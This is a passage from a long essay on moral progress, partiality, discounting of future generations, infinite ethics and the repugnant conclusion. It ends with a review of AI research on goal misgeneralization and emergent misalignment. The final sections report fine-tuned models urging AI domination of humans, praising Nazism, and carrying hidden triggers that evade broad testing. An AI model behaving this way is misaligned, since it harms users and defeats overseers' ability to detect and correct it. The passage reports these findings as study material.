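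If Cofnas is right, liberal values spread partly because people accept them once they have enough power to refuse the alternatives. Foot-binding and slavery lasted because the people they harmed had no such power. So although Cofnas's explanation undermines Huemer's case for moral realism, it still gives us a reason to trust the values that spread, whether or not moral truths exist.

That reason doesn't guarantee that they will keep prevailing. Huemer thought democracy was poised to spread across the world, but the V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

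### Gods, ancestors and prisoners

The widening circle may also look more impressive than it is because people choose which cases to count. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that writers on moral progress notice those whom people have begun to care about and forget those whom people have stopped caring about. Ancient Greeks discussed the wishes of their gods in public assemblies. Many societies treated snakes or cows as sacred and fed their dead ancestors. Attitudes to killing the very young have moved back and forth. Early Roman law required fathers to kill severely deformed newborns, Christians later banned infanticide, and many countries now permit abortion.

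One of Gwern's examples is New College, Oxford, which William of Wykeham founded in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, the prayers have dwindled to two a year.

Some of these losses reflect a change in what people believe exists, rather than in whom they care about. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued that it is no moral advance to stop executing witches if you have merely stopped believing in them, just as a man isn't humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks there are no mice. The same argument also works against part of Gwern's list, since people who neglect the god Pan are not callous if they don't believe he exists.

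The dead are a harder case because everyone agrees that William of Wykeham existed, but people disagree about whether anyone can still harm him. Prisoners exist and can suffer, so changing beliefs can't excuse their treatment. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. This abuse is a serious failure of moral concern, but it is harder to show that earlier societies, which hanged people for theft, cared more about prisoners.

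*The moral circle is not a circle* similarly argues that factory farming, despite causing enormous suffering, probably didn't narrow people's moral concern in the West, because farm animals were already well outside the circle. Gwern suggests calling the moral circle a "shifting circle". That seems fair for the whole of history, but it doesn't weaken the case against slavery, since no discovery about enslaved people ever gave anyone a good reason to exclude them from moral concern.

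### When including more people is not enough

A rule can also get worse as it covers more people. If a medieval king who hanged peasants for stealing cabbages began to hang noblemen for it too, he would be treating his subjects more equally, but it would be better if he hanged no one for it.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, therefore treat inclusion as only one kind of moral progress. People can also make progress by obeying good rules more often, acting from better motives or dropping prohibitions that were never justified. How they bring about a change matters too. Buchanan and Powell contrast the American Civil War, in which they estimate that around 700,000 combatants died, with abolition in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless. The two cases do differ, but less than this description suggests, because the British killed hundreds of enslaved people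 while putting down a rebellion in Jamaica shortly before Parliament abolished slavery.

Buchanan and Powell offer a better guide than the number of people who share a belief. They argue that moral judgements are more reliable when people have good information, can hear other points of view and are not so unequal that some can ignore others. They retell a story from Alexis de Tocqueville about an affectionate grandmother in pre-revolutionary France. She mentioned in a letter to her daughter that the authorities had broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she called this a fine example. She was capable of great kindness, but did not extend it to the protesters because they were so far below her in rank. If every aristocrat in France had agreed with her, we would have learned very little about whether the punishment was right.

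Inequality can also make false beliefs look true. If a country bars women from all but the most basic schooling, few women will have a chance to show what they could do with more. People may then take the lack of learned women as proof that women can't learn. This mistake would seem better confirmed the longer it lasted and the more people shared it.

### Did evolution choose our values?

If natural selection shaped everyone's moral beliefs, people could share those beliefs whether or not they were true. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses this possibility to challenge moral realists. Creatures that think they should help their children leave more descendants than creatures that think they should attack them. That would explain why people nearly everywhere believe they should stay alive, return favours and do more for their own children than for strangers.

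Realists then have two options. They can say that evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, but then we would have many true moral beliefs only by luck. Or they can say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street considers this bad science, because we can explain why parents look after their children without supposing that they first discovered a moral fact.

Huemer replies that liberal values are not what we would expect from evolution. They oppose some of the attitudes it most likely produced, such as favouring one's own group, and they spread much too quickly for genetic change to explain. The end of racial segregation in the United States in the 1960s, for example, was not caused by a gene for racism dying out. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution produced every moral belief directly, but Street allows for culture and reflection. She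 worries that when we reflect on one value, we have to rely on others that evolution has also influenced.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) defends realism by considering what follows if a moral claim is true and what follows if it is false. If pain is usually bad, evolution gave us a true belief, though not because it was true. If pain is not usually bad, many of our values are badly mistaken, and a sceptical conclusion would be correct. Skarsaune thinks Darwin gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. But this doesn't help us find out which case we are in.

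*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) argues that evolution can explain why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why anyone would accept that everyone's good matters equally. If so, the evolutionary argument against trusting our values casts doubt on partial concern but not on impartial concern.

The argument that evolution discredits our partiality, and so supports wider values, faces serious objections. Evolution also explains why we think suffering is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, argues that if an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality, it discredits that belief too. Without that belief, someone who counts everyone's suffering equally has no reason to count it at all. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that the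 appeal of impartial benevolence can also be debunked.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that a special duty to one's children could be self-evident if impartial benevolence can be, since most people would find it at least as obvious. Crisp still thinks impartial concern has an advantage over selfishness. If we met aliens who wasted happiness for no reason, we would doubt their rationality. We would have less reason to doubt it if they gave no special weight to their own happiness.

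### A parent's duty to one child among many

If wider moral concern is always better, a mother's special concern for her son is a defect. She could probably do more good by teaching a child who has no school than by spending the evening helping her son with his homework. The English philosopher William Godwin came close to saying this in 1793, when he argued that if a fire threatened both a great writer and the writer's servant, we should save the writer, even if the servant were our own mother.

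Most impartialists give a gentler answer, which is that everyone can follow the rule "look after your own children". Suppose 100 parents each have one child and ten hours a week to spare. An hour spent on their own child, whom they know well, does 3 units of good, and an hour spent on anyone else's does 1. If the parents all look after their own children, they do 3,000 units of good a week. If they divide their time equally among all 100 children, they do only 1,020. Someone who cared equally about every child would therefore want parents to favour their own.

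This reply shows that many people can follow a value that tells each of them to help only a few. But the reply has limits, because money can help a child the giver doesn't know well. The $1,000 that buys a rich child a better bicycle might do far more good for a poor child who needs medicine. The rule also leaves out orphans. Parents who favored their own children only for impartial reasons would have to give away much more than most do.

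The rule's form doesn't justify it either, because everyone could follow "favour your own race" just as easily. To explain why favouring your own race is worse, we have to look at what it does to people whose race has less money and power, as we did with the warlord who was happy for other warlords to attack him.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams had a different objection. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If the man's reason is that she is his wife and that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, Williams thought he has had "one thought too many". She would presumably hope that he was thinking only of her. An impartialist can reply that the rule explains why his devotion is good, and that he doesn't have to think of the rule when he acts. But his devotion would still be justified only as long as the calculation supported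 it.

Abolition doesn't require anyone to give up this kind of love. A mother can refrain from enslaving anyone without neglecting her son, but she can't give everyone the care she gives him. The lesson of slavery is that nobody should be left without basic protection, which is much easier to accept than the idea that everyone has an equal claim on our time. Buchanan and Powell doubt that we could know whether a fully impartial society, with universal love and no self-interest, would be good for people like us, because it would be so different from anything we have experienced.

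### Whom do people trust?

Psychologists have studied whether people trust those who treat relatives and strangers alike. In *What We Owe to Family* (2020), McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young asked Americans to judge characters in short stories. When each character helped one person and had no choice to make, participants considered those who helped a stranger more moral and trustworthy than those who helped a relative. But when characters had to choose between the two, participants considered those who chose the stranger less moral and less trustworthy. They also judged characters more harshly for neglecting a relative than for neglecting a stranger.

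These ratings measure whether a person seems likely to meet their obligations, not whether impartiality is right. That would also explain why, when a character's job required impartiality, participants put more trust in the one who helped a stranger instead of a relative. A judge has an obligation not to favour a nephew in court, even though uncles ordinarily have obligations to their nephews.

*The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies of different relationships, with 2,086 participants in total. In the parts about impartial helping, characters chose between someone close to them and strangers who needed more help. Participants preferred the more partial characters as friends or spouses, but not as political leaders. This preference was weaker than the one against characters who would harm one person to save several. Participants also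 trusted those characters with less money in an economic game. The questions about friends and spouses measure suitability for those roles, and someone poorly suited to them could still be a very good health minister.

A much larger experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic found that impartiality can make leaders more trusted. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto and colleagues recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries. Some dilemmas were about whether a country should keep medical supplies for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good. Participants trusted leaders more if they wanted to help everyone equally, although participants might have gained more from a leader who put their own country first. They trusted leaders less if they were willing to sacrifice some people to save others.

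In the experiment's final analysis, 17,591 participants rated how much they trusted the leaders, and 12,638 voted for a leader to take charge of a donation to UNICEF, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. The vote better measures whether people expect a leader to be honest, because it had consequences. Impartial leaders did better on both measures.

Later work confirms that impartiality does more harm in personal relationships. In *Biased Benevolence* (2022), Law, Campbell and Gaesser reported four studies in which participants judged people who could do more good by helping someone distant instead of someone closer to them. Participants found helping the distant person less morally acceptable when it meant not helping someone closer. They were also less willing to cooperate with a person who made this choice, and expected that person to have worse relationships.

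All these studies measure how trustworthy people seem, which can differ from how they behave. In another experiment from 2018, Capraro and colleagues asked participants whether they would kill one person to save several others, then had them play economic games for money. Other people expected those who refused to kill to be more generous and trustworthy, but in the games they behaved no better than the rest. People who put strangers first may likewise be better friends than others expect.

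## Equal concern for everyone in an endless future

People who will be born in 200 years can't rebel, vote or sign a petition, so they depend on how much weight people living now choose to give them. In the Time × Scope formula, that weight is dᵗ. The dam example uses 0.9 and 1.02 for d, and this small difference soon produces very different weights.

| Years from now | Weight if d = 0.9 | Weight if d = 1 | Weight if d = 1.02 |
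|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 250 | 0.0000000000036 | 1 | 141 |

Suppose the dam brings 100 units of benefit this year and does 1 unit of harm in each of the next 250 years. If d is 0.9, the harm counts as only 9 units, so the dam is worth building. If d is 1, the harm counts as 250 units, and if d is 1.02, it counts as about 7,150. Equal concern for every year is enough to reject this dam.

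The Time × Scope post allowed d to go above 1 to compensate for people's bias towards the present. If people habitually shrink the future by 2% a year, multiplying by 1.02 each year restores it to almost its full size. But if the estimate is already unbiased, the same multiplication makes people living 250 years from now count 141 times as much as we do. With that weighting, a village with grain that never rots would always do more good by saving it for another year, so nobody would ever eat it.

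### Broken glass in a wood

Philosophers have long objected to giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) traces the objection to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. The mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that favouring one generation over another came "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

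Derek Parfit made the same case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the cut is just as painful whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. He also compared time with space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less with each mile between the victim and the person who caused it.

Over long periods, discounting gives results that hardly anyone would accept. At d = 0.9, preventing one death today is worth more than preventing 270 billion deaths 250 years from now. That many deaths would be more than twice the number of people who have ever lived. A weaker discount only delays the problem, since at d = 0.99 preventing one death today is still worth more than preventing about 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

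Economists have good reasons to discount future money. If $100 earns 3% a year after inflation, it will grow to $438 in 50 years, and people who are richer by then will get less out of each extra dollar. But neither reason implies that a broken leg will hurt less in 50 years.

### Doubtful forecasts

A better reason to give the distant future less weight is that we know less about it. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government discounted later welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. At that rate, the welfare of people 250 years from now would still count 78% as much as ours.

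The post's confidence term, ρ(t), could take the form e^(−kt). If k is 0.02, this term almost cancels a d of 1.02, leaving people 250 years away with a weight of 0.95. If confidence depends only on the date, it works like a discount. But uncertainty depends on what we are trying to predict. Physicists can calculate how radioactive a barrel of plutonium will be in 10,000 years, but nobody knows who will win an election in 20 years.

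The philosopher David Thorstad describes a more precise way to allow for uncertainty. In Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism*, a forecaster begins by thinking that an action is as likely to do good as harm. A forecast then predicts a benefit of s. The forecaster's best estimate becomes D × s, where

D = 1 / (1 + noise in the forecast / spread of plausible effects)

Both quantities are variances, which measure how widely numbers are scattered. If the two variances are equal, D is 0.5, and the forecaster should treat a predicted benefit of 100 as 50. If the noise is nine times as large as the spread, D is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 10.

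D resembles a discount, but research can raise D by making forecasts less noisy. No discovery about the world could show that later pain matters more or less. Uncertainty also doesn't always reduce an estimate to almost nothing. Suppose similar dams have done 40 units of harm on average, and a noisy forecast for this one is 100. With D at 0.1, the best estimate is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, whereas a 90% discount on the forecast would give 10.

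### What we owe people alive today

Equal concern could demand a great deal from people alive now. If the population stayed at 10 billion for 500 million years and everyone lived for 73 years, there would be about 7 million future people for each person alive today. Ramsey worked out how much people should save if every generation counted equally, and in one of his examples a family saves more than half its income.

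Parfit answered that if a sacrifice is too great, we should say nobody has to make it, rather than pretend that the people it would help matter less. A doctor can refuse to work a hundred hours a week without believing the patients at the end of the list matter less.

Special duties to people close to us don't justify a steady discount either. Parents may owe more to their children than to strangers, but we have no closer ties to people 400 years from now than to people 500 years from now. Yet at d = 0.9, the first group would count nearly 38,000 times as much as the second.

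Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, argues that neither the present nor the future should dictate a society's choices. A discounted total breaks this rule in favour of the present. As long as there is a limit to how good or bad life can get, a plan that is ahead will stay ahead whatever happens after some distant date. Judging plans only by their long-run average favours the future, because it ignores any finite number of generations, however miserable. Chichilnisky proposes adding a discounted total to a term for the very long run. This gives both the present and the future some influence, but it still counts the next century for less than this one, so it falls short of equal concern for everyone.

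### A future with no last generation

Setting d at 1 works as long as the future ends. If it never ends, almost every tolerable future has an infinite total, so we can't use totals to tell which is best. Discounting avoids this problem. At d = 0.9, a welfare of 1 in every year forever adds up to 10.

The future may well be finite, and in *On infinite ethics* Carlsmith accepts that current physics suggests we can affect only a finite part of the universe. But he argues that we can't be certain of this, and that any adequate ethics should rank an infinite heaven above an infinite hell.

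Economists describe an endless future as a stream, which lists the welfare of each generation in turn. Compare these two:

x = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

y = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

One method, called overtaking, compares running totals. The totals for x are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, and those for y are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and so on. Overtaking ranks x higher because x is ahead after every odd generation and level after every even one. Discounting also ranks x higher. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, x is worth 5.26 and y 4.74, and x stays ahead by more than 0.5 however close d gets to 1.

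But x wins only because of the order in which we list the generations, as Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008) point out in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*. If we swap the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth and so on in both streams, x becomes y and y becomes x. The method then reverses its ranking of the two options, although every generation still has the same welfare under each.

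Calling the streams equally good causes a different problem. Suppose we add a generation with a welfare of 0 to the start of each:

0, x = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

0, y = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The upper stream is now identical to y, so if x and y are equally good, the upper stream is as good as x. But x is better than the lower stream, because its first generation has 1 instead of 0 and every other generation has the same. Adding the same generation to two equally good futures would therefore make one better than the other. Asheim and colleagues prefer to leave x and y unranked.

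### Why no score can treat every generation equally

Most of this research starts from two principles. Here ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is exactly as good as".

- Pareto: a stream is better if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none. If xₜ ≥ yₜ for every t, and xₜ > yₜ for some t, then x ≻ y.
- Finite anonymity: it doesn't matter which generation has which level of welfare. If we can turn x into y by rearranging a finite number of generations, then x ∼ y.

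The second principle has to be limited to finite rearrangements because allowing unlimited ones would contradict Pareto. Suppose generations 4, 8, 12 and so on have good lives in one future, generations 2, 4, 6 and so on have good lives in another, and all other generations have bad lives. The second future is better for infinitely many generations and worse for none, so it is better under Pareto. Yet both futures contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so we can rearrange either to match the other, and the unlimited principle would rank them as equal.

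Even with this limit, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function that scores every stream with a real number can obey both principles. The proof needs only two levels of welfare, 0 and 1. Suppose there were such a function.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. The list 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, … eventually reaches each of them.
2. For any real number r between 0 and 1, build a stream called Low(r), in which generation n has 1 if qₙ is less than r and 0 if it isn't. Then change the first 0 to a 1 and call the result High(r).
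3. By Pareto, High(r) scores more than Low(r), so there is a gap between their scores.
4. Now take a larger number, s. Low(s) has a 1 wherever Low(r) does, and also for infinitely many generations whose fractions lie between r and s. High(r) has only one more 1 than Low(r). If that 1 is somewhere Low(s) has a 0, we can swap it with a 0 from one of those infinitely many generations. By anonymity, the swap doesn't change the score of High(r). Low(s) is now better for infinitely many generations and worse for none, so it scores more than High(r).
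5. The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and every gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

We can rank things without scoring them, and the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can obey both principles. Zame outlines the argument. We first rank one stream above another whenever rearranging finitely many of its entries would make it better than the other for at least one generation and worse for none. This leaves many pairs unranked, including 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but a theorem guarantees that the ranking can be extended consistently to cover them.

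The theorem doesn't show what that way is. It relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they have made infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with shoes and socks. Given infinitely many pairs of shoes, we can choose one from each pair by always taking the left shoe, but we have no such rule for socks because the two in each pair are identical.

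Zame proved that nobody can explicitly define a complete ranking of this kind and then prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it obeys both principles. Luc Lauwers supported this conclusion by showing that any such ranking implies that a non-Ramsey set exists, another object that mathematicians know only through the axiom of choice. Zame's paper also contained an error about how many pairs these rankings leave undecided, which Greinecker and Nielsen corrected in a note with the same title. They showed that Zame's main results still hold, and that a ranking can decide between almost all pairs of streams. We still couldn't use such a ranking to find out which of two streams is better.

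Weaker principles can make scores possible again. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) require only that if one stream is worse than another for no generation and better for all but a finite number, it must score higher. They prove that a score can then treat generations equally if the possible levels of welfare don't include a sequence ordered like the negative and positive whole numbers, with no lowest or highest member. Whole-number levels from 1 upwards would allow such a score, but a scale that includes every number between 0 and 1 would not.

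Their method treats every generation equally. For levels from 1 upwards, it first counts the generations at level 1, and the stream with fewer ranks higher. It breaks ties by counting those at level 2, and so on. But once infinitely many generations are at some level, no higher level affects the score. The streams 1, 2, 1, 2, … and 1, 100, 1, 100, … both have infinitely many generations at level 1, so they get the same score, although half the generations are far better off in the second.

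People who don't add up welfare face similar problems. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find that many other theories have a related conflict between choosing what is better for each person and choosing what is sure to turn out better overall. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

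### Ten trillion lives barely worth living

Equal concern also leads to problems when the number of people is finite. Suppose one population has 10 billion people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 80, for a total of 800 billion. Another has 10 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 0.1, for a total of 1 trillion. Anyone who judges populations by total welfare must prefer the second population. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

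Judging by average welfare avoids that consequence but has an even worse one. If everyone alive is in agony at a welfare level of −100, creating more people at −99 raises the average, so it would count as an improvement.

Parfit also showed that we can reach the repugnant conclusion by steps that each seem reasonable. We start with 10 billion people at 80 and add another 10 billion at 40 without affecting anyone else. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people are glad to be alive. Next, we put all 20 billion at 65. This seems better, since the total, the average and equality all go up. Repeating these two steps gives larger and larger populations with lower and lower welfare, until everyone's life is barely worth living. To avoid this result, we have to reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better.

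The example counts against judging populations of different sizes by their total welfare, but not necessarily against equal concern. We can give equal weight to everyone who will ever live without thinking there ought to be more of them. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory of population ethics could be adequate even if it implied the repugnant conclusion. Some of them accepted the conclusion itself, while others thought researchers had spent too much effort trying to avoid it.

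### Where moral theories part company

The blogger Scott Alexander described a general version of this problem in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018). People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms in the world probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander thinks moral theories similarly agree about familiar choices but disagree about extreme ones, like train lines that share a track through the city centre before leaving for different suburbs.

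| Choice | Highest total welfare | Highest average welfare | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a cheap vaccine to the children in greatest need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give a million comfortable people 10 units each at a cost of 1 to the worst-off person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have 10 trillion people at 0.1 instead of 10 billion at 80 | Yes | No | No |

A century of successful vaccination would support all three theories equally, just as centuries of keeping promises don't show whether to keep one made at gunpoint. This is a good reason to test values on larger populations and longer periods, where the theories have different implications. But our judgement of those implications may be less reliable. Nobody has experience with a population of 10 trillion, and most of us can't imagine how it differs from 10 billion. Alexander suspects that the moral intuitions we formed where the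 theories agree may not help us choose between them where they differ.

### Asteroids and everyday choices

How much this matters depends on how often ordinary decisions involve such extremes. According to longtermism, the best option in many decisions is whichever is best for the long-term future. Thorstad argues that this is true of fewer decisions than many longtermists think, even if future people matter as much as we do.

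One reason is that most effects fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population or poverty between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Another is that possible benefits and harms often cancel out in our estimates, because we can't tell which is more likely. A third is that we don't know about many of our options. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on exactly the right days might change history for the better, but a donor has no way of finding those children.

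Thorstad's best case for longtermism is the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95% of the asteroids near Earth that are more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. Suppose the survey prevents such a disaster for one century, and that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If we expect 10 trillion future lives, the survey saves

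10,000,000,000,000 × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives

in expectation, at about $42,000 each. (Thorstad gives a figure of $7, which would be right if the one-in-a-million chance already included the chance of an impact.) Charities can save a life today for several thousand dollars, so the survey looks worse than the best of them on this estimate. If we expect a thousand times as many future lives, the cost falls to $42 and the survey looks much better. Some estimates of the number of future lives are vastly higher still.

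Asteroids are unusually predictable, and extinction is permanent, so Thorstad's doubts are weaker here than elsewhere. In most other decisions, equal concern for future people will lead to much the same choices as concern for people alive now.

### If a value fails at infinity

Equal concern for future generations may be reliable within limits, like Newton's laws, which engineers still use to build bridges although the laws fail for objects moving close to the speed of light. If the dam's effects end after 250 years, the futures with and without it are identical from then on, so we can compare them by adding up the differences over those 250 years, even though both totals are infinite. Carlsmith makes the same point about helping a finite number of people in an infinite world: "Size of drop, not size of bucket." The impossibility results mostly cause trouble when futures keep differing forever.

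The dam's effects may never end, though. The dam will change where people live and whom they meet, and so who is born in every later generation. We can still compare the two futures if we have no reason to expect these remote effects to be better in one than in the other. But our confidence in the decision then depends on our ignorance of the distant future as well as our knowledge of the next 250 years.

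Einstein's theory explains why Newton's laws work at low speeds and roughly where they stop working, but there is no accepted theory of infinite ethics that does the same for equal concern.

Infinity can also affect ordinary decisions through tiny probabilities. Suppose one button is certain to create a happy world that lasts for trillions of years, and another has a tiny chance of creating one that lasts forever. Someone who multiplies each outcome's value by its probability must press the second button, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. Carlsmith notes that the infinite prize could be a single, slightly happy lizard floating in space forever. The best response is probably to limit how much tiny probabilities can affect a decision. That would change how we handle risk, but we could still give equal weight to everyone's welfare.

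We should also be careful about trusting a value because it handles endless futures well. If welfare is bounded, discounting at d = 0.9 gives every endless stream a finite score, ranks all streams consistently, obeys Pareto and is easy to write down. But it passes these tests only because it gives up equal concern, and it would have us prevent one death today rather than 270 billion deaths in 250 years.

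## Goals learned by AI systems, tested in new situations

Nobody writes down the goals an AI system learns in training, so researchers can't work out what they imply in the way a philosopher can work out what the written principle of equal concern implies for an endless future. Researchers have to infer the goals from what the system does, and two different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour until the situation changes.

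### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play the game using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

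Going right therefore earned as many points as going for the coin. To find out which goal the agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure, in which agents keep their skills in a new situation but pursue an unintended goal, is called goal misgeneralization. It differs from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

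A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. An agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of test levels, while a program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents might have learned to reach the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. This behaviour was predictable, but useless to anyone who wanted the coin.

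The agent in the 2023 paper had trained successfully on 100,000 different levels, but an agent with either goal would have succeeded on all of them, so its success is no evidence about which goal it had. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins across the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. More variation was needed in mazes, where an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

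A few situations in which two goals lead to different actions are therefore better evidence of which one a system has learned than thousands in which they lead to the same action. If a child never takes a sister's sweets, seeing what the child does with a lost wallet in the park is a better test than watching for another year at home.

But the intended goal isn't always the better one. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people. Natural selection favored those who left more descendants, yet most people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, and few of us would want to correct this. A misgeneralized goal differs from the one that training rewarded, but that difference is a reason for concern only if the rewarded goal was good.

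### From insecure code to advice about ruling the world

Language models can also carry bad behaviour far beyond the situations in which they learned it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer in the training data contained an undisclosed security flaw.

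As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked about things that had nothing to do with code, it also said that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers hadn't intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

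Three comparisons help to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained to accept harmful requests did accept them, but didn't become hostile in general. Insecure code had no similar effect when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

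Training data doesn't have to be obviously harmful to make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, so numbers with bad associations, such as 666, came up often. They then removed the instruction and trained other models on the numbers alone. These models also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data.

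If we trusted a disposition more because it extends to new subjects, we would have to trust this one more as it spread from code to medical advice. A defender can reply that wide testing exposed the problem, since someone who looked only at the code would have thought it was merely careless. That is a good argument for testing AI systems widely, but wide tests can still miss problems. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also produce a model that is misaligned only when a message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. Such a model could pass a test of a thousand varied questions if none of them included that word.

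### How common is emergent misalignment?

The 20% figure makes the effect look more common than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original researchers chose those eight questions for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code. Training on insecure code made only two of the 12 consistently more misaligned, and both were very large. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because the two kinds of learning overlapped in the model they studied.

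Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader test, with eight open models and 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data, and scored each change as

Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

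If a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has gone half the way to 100%. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its score. The training method may have had less effect on Qwen because of its unusual design.

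Six of the eight models scored about 0.2 or more, which looks much worse than Schreiber and Goldstein's results. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on insecure code and asked the original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was also zero. Training on wrong or harmful advice had stronger effects.

But even insecure code made the models more discriminatory, which the eight questions did not detect. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.43 for deception and less than 0.07 for every other behaviour. A single overall rate shows fairly well how much a model has changed but is a poor guide to what it will do next.

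### A new character, or ordinary learning?

According to one popular explanation, the model has taken on a different persona, a character with its own typical behaviour. Language models learn from text by all kinds of people, so they can imitate both a conscientious doctor and a con artist. Training on insecure code may strengthen the parts of the model that represent malicious characters, and so change its answers to other questions. Betley and colleagues cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature of this kind inside models. Other studies have made models more or less misaligned by adjusting similar features.

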